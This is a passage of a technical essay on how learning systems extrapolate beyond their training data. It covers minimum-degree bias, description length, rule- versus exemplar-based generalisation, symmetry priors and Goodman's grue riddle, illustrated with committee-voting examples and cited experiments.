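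The task with two kinds of bracket is a counterexample to the first half. The search replaced a perfect 579-bit network with a 327-bit one that fitted the training data slightly worse and had a test loss 2 per cent above the optimum. The weights-only search found a 490-bit network with the optimal test loss, but its combined score, model plus data, was about 154 bits worse than the imperfect network's (own calculation). This is how the objective is meant to work, since it allows some misfit in return for a shorter model. A shorter perfect network may exist, but the search didn't find one.

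These experiments also provide little evidence about strings longer than those in training. Only the tests for aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ included longer strings, covering 1,000 more values of n. The loss weights each string by its probability, and if the longest training string has n = 20, all longer strings together make up about 0.08 per cent of the weight (own calculation). A network could handle many of them badly without much effect on the score. For brackets, the test strings had at most 10 symbols, while training strings could have up to 200.

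The better evidence on length comes from earlier work by the same research group. Lan and colleagues report that networks evolved under a description-length objective in 2022 were correct for strings of any length on aⁿbⁿ and on matched brackets of one kind. Abudy and colleagues report that the search failed with two kinds of bracket. Minimizing description length can therefore produce exact extrapolation on small counting tasks, provided that the encoding gives a counter a short description and the search can find it.

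For larger networks, finding the shortest description is the harder part. Shaw and colleagues prove that Transformers have description-length objectives that compress any dataset as well as the best possible two-part code, up to an additive constant, as the network's resources grow. They also built a version that gradient descent can optimise. On an algorithmic task, a compact solution they constructed by hand generalised well and scored well on this objective, but standard optimisers starting from random weights did not find such solutions.

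*Prequential coding* measures description length without encoding the weights. A learner predicts each label after training on the earlier ones, and its total log loss is the code length. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the prequential regret, roughly the excess of this total over the code length under the true distribution, is an upper bound on a form of description length for the trained parameters. This may make description length easier to estimate for real networks. However, the total depends only on predictions for inputs from the training distribution, so it does not show what a network will output on the two missing ballots.

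A short description can even cause a bad extrapolation. Yang and colleagues compare how a language model solves nested problems with ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, where it sees everything it has written so far, and with a recursive version, where it solves each subproblem in a fresh context and passes back only the answer. If an inner result happens to equal the final answer throughout training, a chain-of-thought model can learn to copy it, which is a shorter rule than doing the calculation.

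In their experiments, the chain-of-thought model failed on traces only modestly longer than those in training, while the recursive model stayed accurate on much longer ones. They describe the recursive restriction as a change of description language, in which any rule that uses text outside the current subproblem has infinite length. On this account, the improvement came from excluding those rules, and a stronger preference for short rules in the original language would not have produced it.

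### Short programs and low degree

A function with a short description can have the highest possible degree. The parity of 40 votes is the product of all 40 variables, so it has degree 40, but a one-line program can compute it by multiplying the inputs.

Now take a polynomial of degree 2 in the same 40 variables and choose the sign of each of its 780 pairwise products by coin toss. Its degree is low, but describing it requires listing the signs, at one bit each. Nannen gives a counting argument that fewer than one in a thousand strings can be compressed by more than 10 bits, because there are too few short programs. The signs therefore need at least 770 bits, with a probability above 99.9 per cent (own calculation).

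A lower-degree polynomial isn't necessarily shorter, even when the description language is polynomials. Written out term by term, majority has four terms and the minimum-degree interpolator has five, because two quadratic terms replace majority's single cubic term.

The difference matters most when a rule has to extend to longer inputs. Suppose the target is the parity of 40 variables and the last 20 are frozen at +1 throughout training. The minimum-degree interpolator multiplies only the first 20. In a language with a loop over the whole input, "multiply all the inputs" is shorter than "multiply the first 20 inputs", because the second program also has to specify where to stop. The shortest program therefore includes the frozen variables, and it gives the right parity when they start to vary.

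The product of 15 variables is a similar case when each training input has at most six entries of -1. The minimum-degree interpolator is a sum of thousands of terms. A fairly short program can compute it from the truncated series, but that program must include the series and the cut-off, which a program for the product doesn't need.

These advantages depend on the loop. If x1 is the only frozen variable and the target is x1x2, the formula "x2" is shorter than any formula for the product, so shortest description gives the same wrong answer as minimum degree. And in a language with only AND, OR and NOT, even checking whether two votes are equal takes four names, so parity no longer has a short description. For this reason, researchers who study Transformers sometimes measure program length in RASP-L, a language restricted to operations that Transformers can learn easily.

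## How to extrapolate by rule or by symmetry

Someone who knows that the committee decides by majority can count the votes in the ballot (-1, -1, +1) and see that the motion fails. Someone with only a file of past ballots might look for the closest matches instead. The ballots (+1, -1, +1) and (-1, +1, +1) each differ from this one by a single vote, and both motions passed, so this one should pass too. For a unanimous no, the motions on the two closest ballots both failed, so this one should fail. Copying the nearest ballots therefore gives the same outcomes as the rule about voter 3, which a preference for low degree also selects (own calculation).

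Psychologists who study how people learn categories distinguish rule-based from exemplar-based extrapolation. Rule-based extrapolation applies a stated condition or procedure to new inputs, regardless of how closely they resemble the training examples. Exemplar-based extrapolation gives a new input the label of the remembered examples it most resembles. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) describe a rule-based learner as using as few features as it needs to separate the categories, and an exemplar-based learner as using many or all of them. Dasgupta et al. expect rules to do better on unfamiliar combinations of features, and exemplars to do better where a domain has many rare exceptions.

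### The held-out-combination test

A simple experiment can distinguish the two. We show a learner three of the four combinations of two binary features, then ask about the fourth, say (-1, -1).

If the label is x1, every interpolator has the form x1 + a(1 - x1)(1 - x2). The coefficient of x1x2 is a, so the minimum-degree interpolator has a = 0 and is x1 itself. If the label is x1x2, the minimum-degree interpolator is x1 + x2 - 1, as calculated earlier. The table compares the answers on the missing combination (own calculation).

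| Label | Rule | Nearest examples | Minimum degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | -1 | one +1, one -1 | -1 |
| x1x2 | +1 | both -1 | -3 |

Minimum-degree extrapolation agrees with the rule when the rule uses one feature. It differs from the rule when the rule is an interaction between features, where it predicts the same sign as the nearest examples.

The labels in the second row also fit logical AND, which uses two features just as x1x2 does, so a preference for few features doesn't distinguish between them. Calling extrapolation "rule-based" therefore doesn't specify which rule it follows.

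A preference for few *terms* does favor extrapolating by rule. Dasgupta and colleagues tested logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on labels that depended on one of two features, and included the product of the features as an extra input. Without a penalty on its weights, the classifier behaved partly like an exemplar-based learner. An L2 penalty reduced this tendency, and an L1 penalty, which favors few nonzero weights, removed it.

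Exact fits without noise show a similar pattern. When the label is x1, the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients outputs 0 on the missing combination, which favors neither label, while the fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients is x1. When the label is x1x2, the fit with the smallest absolute sum is x1x2, because its sum is 1 and the sum for x1 + x2 - 1 is 3 (own calculation). A preference for few terms recovers both rules here, if the product is an available term.

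### People and networks on the test

*Similar to the category, but not the exemplars* (Conaway and Kurtz, 2016) tested people on the harder version, which has an interaction. Thirty undergraduates learned to sort squares that varied in size and shading into two categories. One category occupied two opposite corners of the range, for example small dark squares and large light ones. The other occupied only one of the remaining corners. After 96 training trials with feedback, the participants classified squares from across the range, including nine new ones from the empty corner.

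Extending the interaction would put those nine squares in the one-corner category, even though the other category's examples were closer. Nine participants put at least six of the nine squares there. Twenty mostly chose the closer category. Conaway and Kurtz left out one participant with five such responses when they compared the two groups. Both groups had learned the training examples about equally well.

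Two-thirds of the participants gave the same answer as minimum-degree extrapolation (own calculation), so it is hard to regard this kind of extrapolation as peculiar to machines. This doesn't show that people prefer low-degree functions, though, because similarity predicts the same answer. The instructions also didn't encourage participants to look for a rule, and a clearer hint might have changed the split.

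*Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule* (2023) proposes that similarity to remembered examples can affect how people classify new items even when they have a perfect rule, especially when an item closely resembles members of another category, as a bat resembles a bird.

Dasgupta and colleagues used the easier version, where one feature determines the label and the other is a distractor. They write that people typically follow the single feature here, but they tested only machines. Their measure compares performance under two training conditions. In the *zero-shot* condition, the learner never sees one value of the distractor. In the *partial-exposure* condition, it sees that value, but only with one of the two labels. The test pairs that value with the other label. A learner that had found the rule would do equally well in both, because the extra examples in the partial-exposure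 condition also fit the rule.

One experiment trained a small LSTM to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with the presence of the word "film" as the distractor. When the network never saw the word in training, it classified 84 per cent of the test reviews correctly. Adding training reviews that contained the word, all of one sentiment, reduced accuracy on reviews of the other sentiment that contained it to 30.1 per cent, much worse than guessing.

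Image classifiers showed a smaller effect. In one comparison, researchers trained a network to tell men from women using data with no blond men. It classified 60.2 per cent of blond men correctly when the data included blond women, and 75.1 per cent when the researchers removed those women.

This result does not clearly count against minimum-degree bias. The bias predicts the rule whenever one feature determines the label, but that prediction assumes clean features and an exact fit. A network that detects sentiment imperfectly can fit the training data better by using "film", because the word always predicts the label there. The drop in accuracy may therefore come from a sensible use of misleading evidence, without any comparison to stored examples.

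Dasgupta and colleagues checked whether the correlation between the distractor and the label could explain their results. When they changed the mix of examples but kept the correlation the same, most of the drop in accuracy disappeared. But with equal numbers of each label, any other mix with that correlation must contain some examples of the held-out combination (own calculation). The check therefore shows that correlation alone doesn't determine accuracy, but it doesn't test extrapolation to an unseen combination.

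### Keeping one rule when another is broken

Another way to test for rules is to give a network an input that already breaks one of them. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, trained networks on formal languages that each combine two rules. In aⁿbⁿ, for instance, the numbers of a's and b's must be equal and the a's must come first. The prompt "bbaab" breaks the second rule, but adding one a satisfies the first. They call it *rule extrapolation* when a network completes such a prompt so that it satisfies the other rule.

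The table gives the percentage of completions that kept it, averaged over five training runs. Chance means picking every next symbol at random. Mamba is a newer type of sequence model that, like an LSTM, carries a running state along the text.

| Language | Unbroken rule | Chance | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b first, then any string with an even number of a's | even number of a's | 50.0 | 86.2 | 59.1 | 44.5 |
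| b's, then an even number of a's | even number of a's | 50.0 | 100.0 | 95.9 | 6.7 |
| aⁿbⁿ | equal numbers | 15.4 | 37.6 | 29.6 | 65.7 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | equal numbers | 0.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 | 18.7 |
| Two kinds of bracket, nested | square brackets pair up and nest | 12.7 | 54.3 | 64.4 | 98.0 |
| Two kinds of bracket, nesting optional | square brackets pair up | 12.7 | 100.0 | 68.4 | 98.0 |

No architecture was best throughout. In the first two rows, the Transformer kept the even-number rule in only 39.3 and 15.8 per cent of cases even on ordinary prompts, so its failures there are not specific to extrapolation. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the cause is Transformers' well-known difficulty with parity. They report the largest accuracies they measured, so the figures are on the high side.

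In the first row, the first symbol is a frozen bit because every training string starts with b. The minimum-degree version of the stopping rule therefore ignores that symbol and counts a's from the second symbol on. After a prompt that starts with a, it would always stop when the total number of a's is odd and score 0 per cent (own calculation), whereas the LSTM scored 86.2 per cent. One likely reason is that an LSTM applies the same update to every symbol, so it does not have to learn separately how to treat the first position.

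The score depends on how the experimenter divides a language into rules, and Mészáros and colleagues acknowledge that equivalent divisions may exist. For aⁿbⁿ, one could replace "equal numbers" with "there is at least one a, and an equally long run of b's follows every run of a's". Together with the ordering rule, this defines the same language. But after "bbaab", the replacement requires another b, while the original requires another a (own example). A network that output b would score zero even though it followed a rule that fits all the training strings.

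Mészáros and colleagues say they lack a normative reason for calling rule extrapolation rational, and they sketch one based on Solomonoff's prior. When a prompt has probability zero under the training distribution, that distribution does not determine how to continue it, so many sets of next-symbol probabilities remain possible even with unlimited data. Mészáros and colleagues weight these sets by program length, so their account of rules also depends on the choice of programming language.

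In a small pilot, the researchers asked people to complete such prompts for two of the languages after seeing three examples of each. The participants did better than chance but worse than the best network on each language. The researchers draw no statistical conclusions from the pilot.

*Model Successor Functions* (Chang and Bisk, 2025) considers rules that must extend to ever larger cases. It compares them to learning to count, where children first learn the numbers up to about four separately and then grasp a principle that covers all numbers. Its proposed formal definition arranges data into an endless series of increasingly difficult domains, modelled on the natural numbers. A *successor* operation turns each domain into the next, such as three-digit addition into four-digit addition. From some point onward, the same operation must work at every step, and no subsequence of the domains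 may have a simpler one.

This definition rules out unreasonable tests, like expecting a network trained on mazes to write poems, because no such operation leads from mazes to poems. It also makes explicit the assumption behind extrapolating to longer inputs, that harder cases come from easier ones by repeating a step. But the operation only has to be constant from some point onward, and that point may lie beyond the training data. Even if a learner has seen the first 20 domains, the step could change at the 21st without violating the definition (own inference).

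### Symmetry as a prior

An LSTM's identical treatment of every symbol is an example of a symmetry. A symmetry of a function is a change to the input that leaves the output the same or changes it in a known way. The majority function has both kinds, since swapping voters leaves the outcome unchanged and reversing every vote reverses it. Using a symmetry as a prior excludes every interpolator that lacks it.

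If the voters are exchangeable, only the number of yes votes matters. The unseen ballot (-1, -1, +1) has one yes vote, as do (+1, -1, -1) and (-1, +1, -1). Both of those failed, so the unseen ballot must fail too. No training ballot has zero yes votes, so exchangeability alone doesn't determine the outcome of (-1, -1, -1). If yes and no are also symmetric, that ballot must fail, because a unanimous yes passes.

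The second symmetry alone is enough. The ballot (+1, +1, -1) passed, so the ballot with every vote reversed, (-1, -1, +1), must fail as well (own calculation).

Symmetry can also change what low degree favours. Among exchangeable functions, the outcomes for zero, one and two no votes are 1, 1 and -1, and the lowest-degree continuation is a quadratic that reaches -5 at three. If the output has to be +1 or -1, there are two candidates, with cubic coefficients of size 1/2 and 3/4, and majority has the smaller one (own calculation). Low degree alone gave the wrong outcome on (-1, -1, +1), but it leads to majority on both ballots once the voters are exchangeable.

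### A penalty for asymmetry

Abbe and colleagues tried to correct the minimum-degree bias by adding a symmetry to the training objective. Their target had 15 variables arranged in a circle and added up the products of every three neighbours:

x0x1x2 + x1x2x3 + ... + x14x0x1

The target function takes 15 variables arranged in a circle, each equal to 1 or -1, and adds up the products of every three neighbours (x0x1x2 + x1x2x3 + ... + x14x0x1). Moving every variable one place round the circle leaves this sum unchanged. The training data never included inputs where x0, x1 and x2 were all -1. A Transformer trained in the ordinary way learned the other 14 products but replaced x0x1x2 with lower-degree terms.

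They then added a penalty equal to the average of

(f(x) - f(π(x)))²

where x is a random input and π is a random rearrangement of its variables. At each training step they estimated this from 256 inputs and one rearrangement. These inputs need no labels, so the penalty can compare the network's outputs in the unseen region with its outputs elsewhere without revealing any answers. Over ten runs, the error fell from 8.14 ± 0.9 to 0.95 ± 0.13, and the network mostly recovered the missing product.

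This is good evidence that a symmetry penalty can change an extrapolation. It is a little surprising that this penalty worked, because it averages over all rearrangements of the variables, while the target keeps its value only under rearrangements that preserve the circle. The penalty is zero only for functions that treat all 15 variables alike, so it is positive even for the correct answer.

The penalty seems to have worked because it is larger for the minimum-degree interpolator (about 37.8) than for the target (about 29.0). The interpolator's extra terms involve only x0, x1 and x2, which makes it more lopsided. Among mixtures of the two functions, the penalty is lowest when the coefficient of x0x1x2 is about 0.85, so even a perfect fit to the training data would not fully recover the product (own calculation). If the error is an average over all inputs, this would account for only about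 0.2 of it. The rest of the error may come from the network fitting the training data less accurately to reduce the penalty.

A penalty restricted to rotations of the circle would match the target better. Every input with x0, x1 and x2 all at -1 can be rotated into the training support, except the one where all 15 variables are -1, so rotational symmetry would determine the target's value on 4,095 of the 4,096 unseen inputs. Reversing all signs determines the remaining value, as it did for the unanimous no among the three voters, because each product of three changes sign (own calculation).

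### Where the symmetry comes from

Abbe and colleagues knew the target when they chose their penalty, as Ma and colleagues did when they chose their mask. Abbe and colleagues leave how to learn a symmetry to future work. An LSTM is symmetric across positions because its designers built it that way. A learner could also pick up a symmetry from other tasks. After seeing many committees, for example, it could discover that most of them treat their members alike. People who read the six ballots probably think of majority because they already know how committees work.

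A learner can count the six ballots as some evidence for exchangeability, because they could have ruled it out and did not. They would have ruled it out if, for instance, the motion had passed with only voter 1 opposed and failed with only voter 2 opposed.

Suppose that, before seeing any ballots, a learner assigns probability 1/2 to "the voters are exchangeable" and 1/2 to "any rule is possible", and spreads each half evenly over the functions it allows. Of the 256 possible functions with outputs of +1 or -1, 16 are exchangeable. A random exchangeable function matches the six observed outcomes with probability 1/8, compared with 1/64 for a random function from all 256. Seeing the ballots therefore raises the probability of exchangeability from 1/2 to 8/9, and the learner becomes 94 per cent sure that the motion fails on (-1, -1, +1) (own calculation).

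This is compatible with the earlier result that the data leave the relative probabilities of the four interpolators unchanged. Majority was 17 times as probable as the rule about voter 3 before the learner received any ballots, because majority belonged to both groups, and it is still 17 times as probable afterwards. If the learner had instead reserved the extra weight for rules that let voter 3 pass a motion alone, it would have assigned a high probability to the opposite outcome after the same six ballots.

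## Whether the answer survives a change of description: Goodman's grue problem

Every ranking so far applies to a description of the ballots, and the same ballots can be described in several ways. One clerk might write down all three votes, while another writes down the first two and notes whether member 3 sided with member 2. Each record can be worked out from the other, so switching between them is a *recoding*, a one-to-one change of description. The choice of record can't affect what the committee would decide on an unseen ballot, but in this case it changes the minimum-degree interpolator's prediction.

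### Green and grue

The classic example of this problem comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who lectured on it in London in 1953 and included it in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (Goodman, fourth edition 1983). Suppose that people have examined many emeralds before some time t, and all of them were green. An object is *grue* if it is green and was examined before t, or if it is blue and was not examined before t. An object is *bleen* if it is blue and was examined before t, or if it is green and was not examined before t. An object can be grue or bleen without ever changing colour.

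Every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green. If these emeralds support "all emeralds are green", they seem to support "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The second claim implies that emeralds not examined before t are blue. Goodman called a predicate *projectible* if its past instances give good reason to expect more of them. His *new riddle of induction* is the problem of saying which predicates are projectible and why.

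The old riddle was David Hume's question of why the past should be any guide to the future. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, explains that Goodman thought it needed no separate answer. We justify deductive rules and the inferences we accept by checking each against the other, and Goodman held that induction works in the same way. He still needed a statement of the inductive rules. An obvious candidate is that a generalisation gains support from its instances, but grue shows that this is wrong as it stands.

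Whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words you start with. Someone who had grown up with grue and bleen would define green as "grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t". This is a problem for many people's first reply to Goodman, which is that grue is illegitimate because its definition mentions a time.

In a more careful version of the reply, the test is whether one can apply a word without knowing how the object relates to some particular time or place. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, object that this test excludes some good predicates and admits some bad ones. "Born in France" fails it, yet a random sample is a good basis for estimating how many members of a group were born in France. We can build a bad predicate that passes by describing each sampled object in so much detail that nothing else fits,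 joining the descriptions with "or", and adding "or is blue". Every object in the sample satisfies this predicate, so projecting it leads to the conclusion that everything else is blue. A network that memorised its training examples and gave an arbitrary answer everywhere else would follow a rule of this kind.

### The same choice in plus and minus ones

Let x1 be +1 if someone examined the emerald before t and -1 otherwise, and let the output be +1 for green and -1 for blue. In training, x1 is frozen at +1 and the output is always +1. "Always green" is the constant 1, which has degree 0, while "always grue" is the function x1, which has degree 1, so minimum-degree extrapolation predicts green.

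Recoding the output as +1 for grue and -1 for bleen multiplies the old output by x1, and multiplying by x1 again recovers the old output. The table shows what the same procedure predicts under the new coding (own calculation).

| Output coding | Outputs in training | Minimum-degree interpolator | Colour predicted after t |
|---|---|---|---|
| green +1, blue -1 | all +1 | constant 1 | green |
| grue +1, bleen -1 | all +1 | constant 1 | blue |

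The training data in the two rows are the same numbers. A network trained from the same random start would end up with the same weights in both cases and give the same output for a later emerald. Whether an output of +1 is a prediction of green or blue depends on how the reader interprets it.

The same reversal happens with inputs. Suppose again that x1 is +1 throughout training and the outputs match x2, so x2 and x1x2 both fit. Define u1 = x1 and u2 = x1x2.

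| Function | Written in x | Written in u |
|---|---|---|
| copy the second vote | x2 (degree 1) | u1u2 (degree 2) |
| check whether the two votes agree | x1x2 (degree 2) | u2 (degree 1) |

Minimum degree selects x2 in the first coding and x1x2 in the second (own calculation). In each coding, the chosen function ignores the frozen bit x1, as the lemma on frozen variables requires. In the first coding, this means that the output stays the same when x1 changes and x2 doesn't, but in the second it means that the output stays the same when x1 and x2 both change, since that leaves x1x2 unchanged.

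For the committee, the second clerk's record consists of u1 = x1, u2 = x2 and u3 = x2x3, where u3 is +1 if members 2 and 3 agree. Since x3 = u2u3, majority becomes

(u1 + u2 + u2u3 - u1u3) / 2

This has degree 2, although majority had degree 3 in the votes. The missing ballots are still those with u1 = u2 = -1, so every other interpolator is majority plus (a + b·u3)(1 - u1)(1 - u2) for some a and b. That product contributes b to the coefficient of u1u2u3, which forces b = 0. It then contributes a to the coefficient of u1u2, which forces a = 0. Majority is therefore the minimum-degree interpolator (own calculation).

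The earlier minimum-degree interpolator becomes (u1 + u2 + 2u2u3 - u3 - u1u2u3)/2, which has degree 3, and majority rule now has the lower degree. Choosing the lowest degree therefore lets member 3 pass a motion alone under the first clerk's record, but applies majority rule to all eight ballots under the second clerk's.

Some of the rival methods also depend on how the ballots are coded. Copying the nearest ballots gave definite answers in the original coding, but in the new coding each unseen ballot has one nearest neighbour that passed and one that failed. No function that treats u1, u2 and u3 as interchangeable fits the six ballots, because the codes (+1, +1, -1) and (+1, -1, +1) have different outcomes (own calculation). This gives symmetry a small advantage as a prior, since a learner that applied it to the wrong variables would at least fail to fit the data, whereas a learner that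 preferred low degree would fit perfectly in either coding.

If we allow contrived recodings, we can get any interpolator. Let f be the minimum-degree interpolator and h any other, and replace the output y by y + f - h. Since f and h agree on the training support, no training output changes. The procedure predicts f for the new output, and translating back gives h (own calculation). We have to choose h in advance to build this recoding, so nobody would use it by accident, whereas the second clerk's record is an ordinary way to take notes.

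### Which recodings are harmless

Multiplying the output by a nonzero constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change which interpolator is chosen. Neither does renumbering the voters or writing -1 for yes instead of +1. These last two are the only kinds of input recoding that preserve the degree of every function.

To prove this (own proof), suppose that a recoding turns the inputs x1, ..., xn into u1, ..., un, all of them +1 or -1, and that every function keeps its degree. Each ui has degree 1 in the new coding, so it must have degree 1 in the old one:

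ui = c0 + c1x1 + ... + cnxn

Suppose two of the coefficients after c0 were nonzero, for example c1 and c2. With the other variables fixed, the four settings of x1 and x2 would give at least three different values. But ui has only two values, so it depends on a single xj. It must equal +1 for one value of xj and -1 for the other, so ui is either xj or -xj. Because the recoding is one-to-one, no two of the ui can use the same xj, so the recoding is a reordering of the variables with some signs flipped.

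For three voters, there are 40,320 one-to-one ways to assign the eight codes to the eight ballots. Only 48 of them, or one in 840, preserve degree (own calculation).

The same 48 recodings are the only ones that do not affect a standard random-feature model. Its random weights have the same bell-shaped distribution for every input, so on average its hidden units relate two ballots only by the number of entries in which they differ. Reordering and sign flips preserve this number for every pair of ballots, and every other recoding changes it for some pairs. For example, the ballots (+1, +1, +1) and (+1, -1, +1) differ in one vote, but in the second clerk's record they differ in two entries (own calculation). The bias toward low degree comes from this measure of closeness, which someone fixed by choosing what each input stands for.

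### Codings with more than two values

Quantities with many possible values can be recoded in more ways. The title of *Gruesome Simplicity* (Priest, 1976) links Goodman's problem to simplicity, and curve fitting illustrates the connection. Suppose that a bacterial culture has 2,000 cells after one hour and 4,000 after two. The lowest-degree polynomial through the two counts is a straight line, which predicts 6,000 cells after three hours. The lowest-degree polynomial through their logarithms is also a straight line, but it predicts 8,000 (own calculation). Each line is as simple as the other in its own coding. A biologist would probably use logarithms, relying on the knowledge that bacteria multiply by dividing.

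In *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, Denys Pushkin, Raphaël Berthier and Emmanuel Abbe tested how the numbers used to code inputs affect what networks learn. Several symbols can be coded as roots of unity, which are points evenly spaced around a circle in the complex plane, with +1 and -1 as the two-point case. They prove that with this coding, random-feature models still approach a polynomial of the lowest degree that fits the training data, as the number of hidden units and then the number of inputs grow.

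Even here, a function's degree can depend on which symbol is assigned to which point. With two points, swapping the codes only flips a sign, but with three, swapping the two complex codes turns x into x², so a function of degree 1 becomes one of degree 2 (own calculation).

If the inputs are ordinary numbers, the bias can disappear. Pushkin and colleagues give a counterexample that has the same form as the emerald problem. The target is always 1, x1 is 1 throughout training, and each of the other inputs takes at least three values. The minimum-degree interpolator is the constant 1. But a random-feature model whose activation function is (1 + z)² approaches

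0.4x1 + 0.6

as the network grows. This is a mixture of 60 per cent "always green" and 40 per cent "always grue". For an emerald examined after t, the output is 0.2, which is on the green side but close to undecided (own calculation).

This happens because of the irrelevant inputs. The activation function squares its input, so each hidden unit produces terms such as x5². If x5 is +1 or -1, x5² is always 1, and these terms supply a constant with almost no increase in weight size. If x5 takes three or more values, x5² varies and the output weights have to cancel it, which also removes most of that constant. Building a constant then takes weights about as large as building x1 does, and gradient descent, which tends towards small weights here, uses some of each (own calculation, which reproduces the 0.4 and 0.6).

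The proportions depend on the activation function. The table gives simulation results for 15 real-valued inputs and 1,024 hidden units. The last column is my calculation of the prediction for an emerald examined after t.

| Activation function | Constant term | Coefficient of x1 | Output at x1 = -1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + z)² | 0.624 | 0.374 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.564 | 0.431 | 0.13 |
| ReLU minus 1 | 0.782 | 0.217 | 0.57 |
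| Softplus (a smoothed ReLU) | 0.789 | 0.208 | 0.58 |
| Sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) | 0.992 | 0.007 | 0.99 |

Only the sigmoid network came close to the constant. Making the random initial weights and biases very small restored the minimum-degree bias for every function in the table except plain ReLU. For (1 + z)², the constant term rose to 0.997. The failure also depends on the target. When the target was x1x2 and at least one of the two factors was always 1 in training, the networks with the four standard activation functions all ended close to the lower-degree x1 + x2 - 1.

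A Transformer did the opposite on both targets. It learned the constant correctly when the inputs were whole numbers from -2 to 2. But on x1x2, with inputs of -1, 0 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.0001, its coefficients settled near those of

(x1 + x2 - x1² + x1x2 - x2² + x1²x2²) / 2

The match is approximate, with the nonzero coefficients between 0.48 and 0.50 in size. At a tenth of that learning rate, the coefficients had not settled after six million steps, although the x1x2 term was already too large for the minimum-degree solution.

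This polynomial has degree 4 and looks arbitrary, but on all nine combinations of -1, 0 and 1 it equals the smaller of the two inputs (own calculation). Taking the minimum fits the training data because, when one factor is 1, the product equals the other factor, which is also the minimum. On inputs of +1 and -1 it is logical AND, which minimum degree selects for this target when outputs must be +1 or -1. So the Transformer's answer is complex as a polynomial but very short in a language with a word for "minimum".

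Replacing each number with two yes-or-no inputs, "is it at least 0?" and "is it 1?", reduces the degree of this rule from 4 to 2, but x1 + x2 - 1 still has degree 1 in that coding (own calculation). Another coding might give this rule the lowest degree, but if we can search for one after seeing the result, the claim that networks prefer low degree no longer predicts anything.

### Degree relative to a chosen set of functions

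A network's architecture can have the same effect as a recoding. Yang Chen and colleagues make this precise in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*. They choose a set of building-block functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, and write every available function as a weighted sum of these blocks. For each degree, the degree profile *relative to that set* gives the sum of the squared weights on the blocks of that degree. If the set consists of all the products of input variables, this is the ordinary degree profile. Changing the blocks changes which functions are available and how the weights are divided among the blocks, but each block's degree is still measured in the original variables.

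They prove that if a random-feature model first projects its inputs onto a few chosen directions, it approaches the minimum-degree interpolator relative to the blocks those directions generate. In their worked example, the target is 4x1 + 3x2, x2 is frozen at +1, and the projection uses two perpendicular directions, 0.8x1 + 0.6x2 and 0.6x1 - 0.8x2. The example is meant to show that the model recovers the target with this projection.

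The example doesn't work as printed, because rotating the two axes leaves the sum of squared weights at degree 1 unchanged. The lowest-ranking fit is still 4x1 + 3, which doesn't include x2. If we keep only the first direction, the only function that fits is 5(0.8x1 + 0.6x2), which is the target (own calculation). The theorem is unaffected. But the corrected example works because the projection rules out every other function, so the preference for low degree plays no part. Choosing that direction also required already knowing that the weights were in the ratio 4 to 3.

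Chen and colleagues also analyse a simplified attention model whose weights depend only on positions. With absolute positions, every pair of positions has its own weight, and the weights between positions that never vary in training stay at zero. With relative positions, all pairs at the same distance share one weight, so the model can apply what it learned on short inputs to longer ones. This version extrapolates correctly if and only if the target depends on no distance longer than those in training. Both versions end at the minimum-degree interpolator, but relative to different blocks. "Distance 2" is a single block with relative positions and a long list of position pairs with absolute ones, much as grue is one word in one language and a longer phrase in another.

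### Replies to Goodman

Few people accept that we have no reason to expect emeralds to be green rather than grue. That would follow if all descriptions were equally good, so philosophers have looked for something that makes green a better description than grue.

Goodman's own answer was *entrenchment*. People have used "green" in many past predictions and have hardly ever used "grue". On his view, a classification becomes right by becoming entrenched, and no prior rightness explains why it did. Scorzato objects in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman’s New Riddle of induction* that it is unclear how to count past uses, since a thousand quick experiments at home should not outweigh one experiment at CERN. A strict preference for old concepts would also favour patching an old theory forever over adopting a simple new one. Neth points out in *Goodman’s New Riddle of Induction Explained in Words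 of One Syllable* that people who were used to grue could defend their habit in the same way.

Entrenchment describes part of what people do, including how readily they see majority in the six ballots. The closest equivalent in a network would be features learned in earlier training, which a network that starts from random weights doesn't have.

Others argue that the difference between green and grue lies in the world. W. V. Quine connected projectible predicates with *natural kinds*, groups whose members really are alike, and suggested that evolution had given us a rough sense of which things are alike. David Lewis held that some properties are objectively more natural than others, whatever language we speak. But it is hard to define likeness or naturalness without assuming the answer. Neth notes that grue things are alike too, since they are all grue. Scorzato adds that quarks are central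 to physics but not obviously more natural than many grue-like concepts, and that one can build absurd theories from natural concepts alone by attaching a long list of exceptions to a crude law.

Even if we knew which variables were natural, low degree in those variables could still give the wrong rule. In the committee example, individual votes are surely more natural than the second clerk's note about agreement, because members cast votes, and agreement is a consequence of how they vote. But minimum degree leads to majority rule only with the second clerk's record, while with individual votes it leads to a rule that lets member 3 pass a motion alone.

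Frank Jackson proposed a counterfactual test in 1975. A predicate is projectible only if the sampled objects that satisfy it would still have satisfied it if they had not been sampled. Grue fails this test because a green emerald in the sample would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but it would have been bleen instead of grue. Thorn and Schurz accept the condition as necessary but not sufficient, because the long "or" predicate described earlier passes it.

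Their own answer adds random sampling. In simulations with 10,000 objects and random samples of 100, the proportion of green objects in the sample differed from the proportion in the population by less than 0.04 on average, even in the worst case. They then defined a version of grue as "green and in the sample, or not green and not in the sample". If every object is green, every sampled object is grue in this sense, but only 1 per cent of the population is, so the sample overestimates the proportion of grue objects by 0.99.

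Thorn and Schurz acknowledge that they could have programmed grue, instead of green, to stay the same whichever objects were in the sample, which would have made grue the reliable property. They choose green because they regard colour as intrinsic to the object. If grue speakers claim the same for grue, Thorn and Schurz think that one side is mistaken about a fact and that science supports green. Their argument seems to me a reasonable source of evidence, though not of certainty, because it bases the choice on what we know about emeralds rather than on the form of the hypothesis.

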